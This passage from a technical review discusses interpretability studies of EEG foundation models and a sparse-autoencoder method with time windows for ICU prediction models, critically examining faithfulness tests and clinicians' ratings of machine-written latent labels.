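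The perturbation test confirmed that, in REVE and usually in CBraMod, latents respond more to losing alpha than to losing one other band. With only one control band, it could not show that they respond more to alpha than to other bands in general. It also did not identify an alpha latent. With TopK, another latent replaces any that drops out, so the average change can be large even if no latent represents alpha. When Cao and colleagues checked the most alpha-sensitive latents on unedited recordings, the latents' correlation with alpha power averaged −0.073, and somewhat more of them fell as alpha rose than rose with it. The absolute correlation averaged 0.143, against 0.101 for comparable latents.

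The result also depends on what is matched. If each response is instead divided by the spectral energy that the edit removed, the ratio is 0.28 and the control band has the larger response in all 27 combinations. The test splits contained only 2, 4 and 15 people, so the exact ratios may not hold for other people.

Sensitivity to a frequency also isn't necessarily clinically meaningful. In *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, LaBraM identified added waves well, but its seizure predictions changed about as much in response to plain noise as to the other edits.

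### Time windows for hospital records

Hospital records are messier than ECGs because their measurements come at different intervals. A nurse may record blood pressure every hour, while a laboratory may measure lactate twice a day. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) designed an autoencoder for such data in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, published in November. They tested it on five models that use data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, or a stay of more than a week. These are small models trained for those predictions, not foundation models.

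The researchers arrange a model's activation vectors in a grid with a row for each hour and a column for each of about 135 variables, such as heart rate or a drug dose. The dictionary has 1,280 latents. Each one reads from at most five variables and writes to at most three, and has up to four time windows, the "islands" of the title. A window has the shape

g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

where μ is its centre and σ its width, between half an hour and 12 hours. A small network sets the centres separately for each patient from the latent's own activations, so a latent for kidney failure can fire on the first day in one patient and the second day in another. The windows multiply the activations. With a centre at hour 20 and a width of 3 hours, an activation of 5 keeps its full value at hour 20, falls to 3.0 at hour 23 and almost vanishes by hour 29. Of the 5,120 possible windows, the autoencoder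 keeps 128 for each patient.

The dictionary is trained only for reconstruction. A separate selector then learns which windows drive each prediction, while the model and the dictionary stay fixed. The selector gives weight to the equivalent of 64 windows. Its loss is low if these windows alone reproduce the model's original output and if removing them weakens that output. Because the dictionary is trained separately from the selector, it describes what the model represents, whether or not that matters for the prediction.

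To measure faithfulness, Yeo and colleagues rank the readings in a patient's record by importance, remove the top 10% to 50% and average the change in the prediction. Their method came first on four of the five models. On the simplest of these, it scored 0.086, compared with 0.063 for the best rival. On the fifth model, STraTS, it scored 0.016 against 0.071.

This ranking depends on how the readings are removed. The method comes first on four out of five models when the researchers replace each reading with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable, which they consider the most realistic option. It comes first on two models when they delete the readings, and on one when they substitute the typical value for all patients. The test also scores the readings that the latents point to, not the latents themselves.

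In a more direct test of the latents, the researchers removed some from the reconstruction and passed the rest to the model's own prediction layer, rather than to a readout trained afterwards. Removing the 26 latents that the selector ranked highest moved the predicted probability of death by 0.170 from the original prediction, compared with 0.099 for 26 chosen at random from the selected latents. Both figures include the reconstruction error, so their difference suggests that the prediction depends on the top latents in particular.

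### What clinicians' ratings measure

A language model wrote a label for each latent, and four hospital clinicians with at least ten years of experience rated 30 of these labels from 1, completely wrong, to 5, accurate and clinically meaningful. Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40. They agreed modestly about individual labels, with a weighted kappa between 0.11 and 0.47 depending on the pair of raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Six of the labels received a 2 from at least one clinician. A common complaint was that a label named a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock, when the variables could not distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

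The clinicians saw each latent's three main variables, how strongly it was associated with death, and the records of up to ten patients. They could use this to judge whether the label fitted the records, but not whether the model uses the latent, because nothing they saw came from the model's later computation. The label for an acidosis latent would look just as good if the prediction layer didn't use that latent. One could test both the labels and the model's use of the latents by removing the 30 rated latents one at a time and checking whether the prediction changes as each label implies.

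Labels can also impress people for reasons unrelated to the model. In another test, the clinicians and a language model compared written explanations based on latents with explanations based on lists of important readings. They mostly preferred the latent-based ones for reasoning in terms of concepts, but the clear advantage disappeared when Yeo and colleagues removed the labels and kept the latents. In a comparison with a fixed clinical standard, the readings that the method marked as important matched signs of organ failure with an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.61, though other readings may also be useful to a model.

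Part of the plausibility comes from the autoencoder's design, since doctors think in episodes that involve a few related variables and the autoencoder can produce almost nothing else. One term in its loss also rewards latents for keeping to a single organ system. Removing the windows and the grouping by organ system lowered a measure of how well latents keep to one system from 91.9% to 36.9%, but hardly changed faithfulness. Faithfulness fell by 58–75% when the limit on the number of variables was removed. The windows therefore make the latents easier to read, but there is little sign that they help to find what drives the prediction.

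These limits also prevent any single latent from representing some concepts. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, can affect temperature, heart rate, breathing, blood pressure, white blood cells and lactate. No latent can use all six, and the loss penalizes combining organ systems. The dictionary would therefore have to split sepsis into pieces, each of which might make sense to clinicians, even if the model represented sepsis as a single concept.

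The groups of variables also seem to reflect the hospital data more than any particular model. When Yeo and colleagues matched latents between one model and each of the other four, 78–88% of the pairs shared at least two of their three main variables, about the same as between two training runs on one model. But matched latents were much less likely to be active in the same patients across models (correlations of 0.11–0.25) than across runs (0.41). One could measure how much the data and the design contribute by training the same autoencoder on a model with random weights, mixing its labels with the real ones, and asking clinicians to rate them all without knowing their source.
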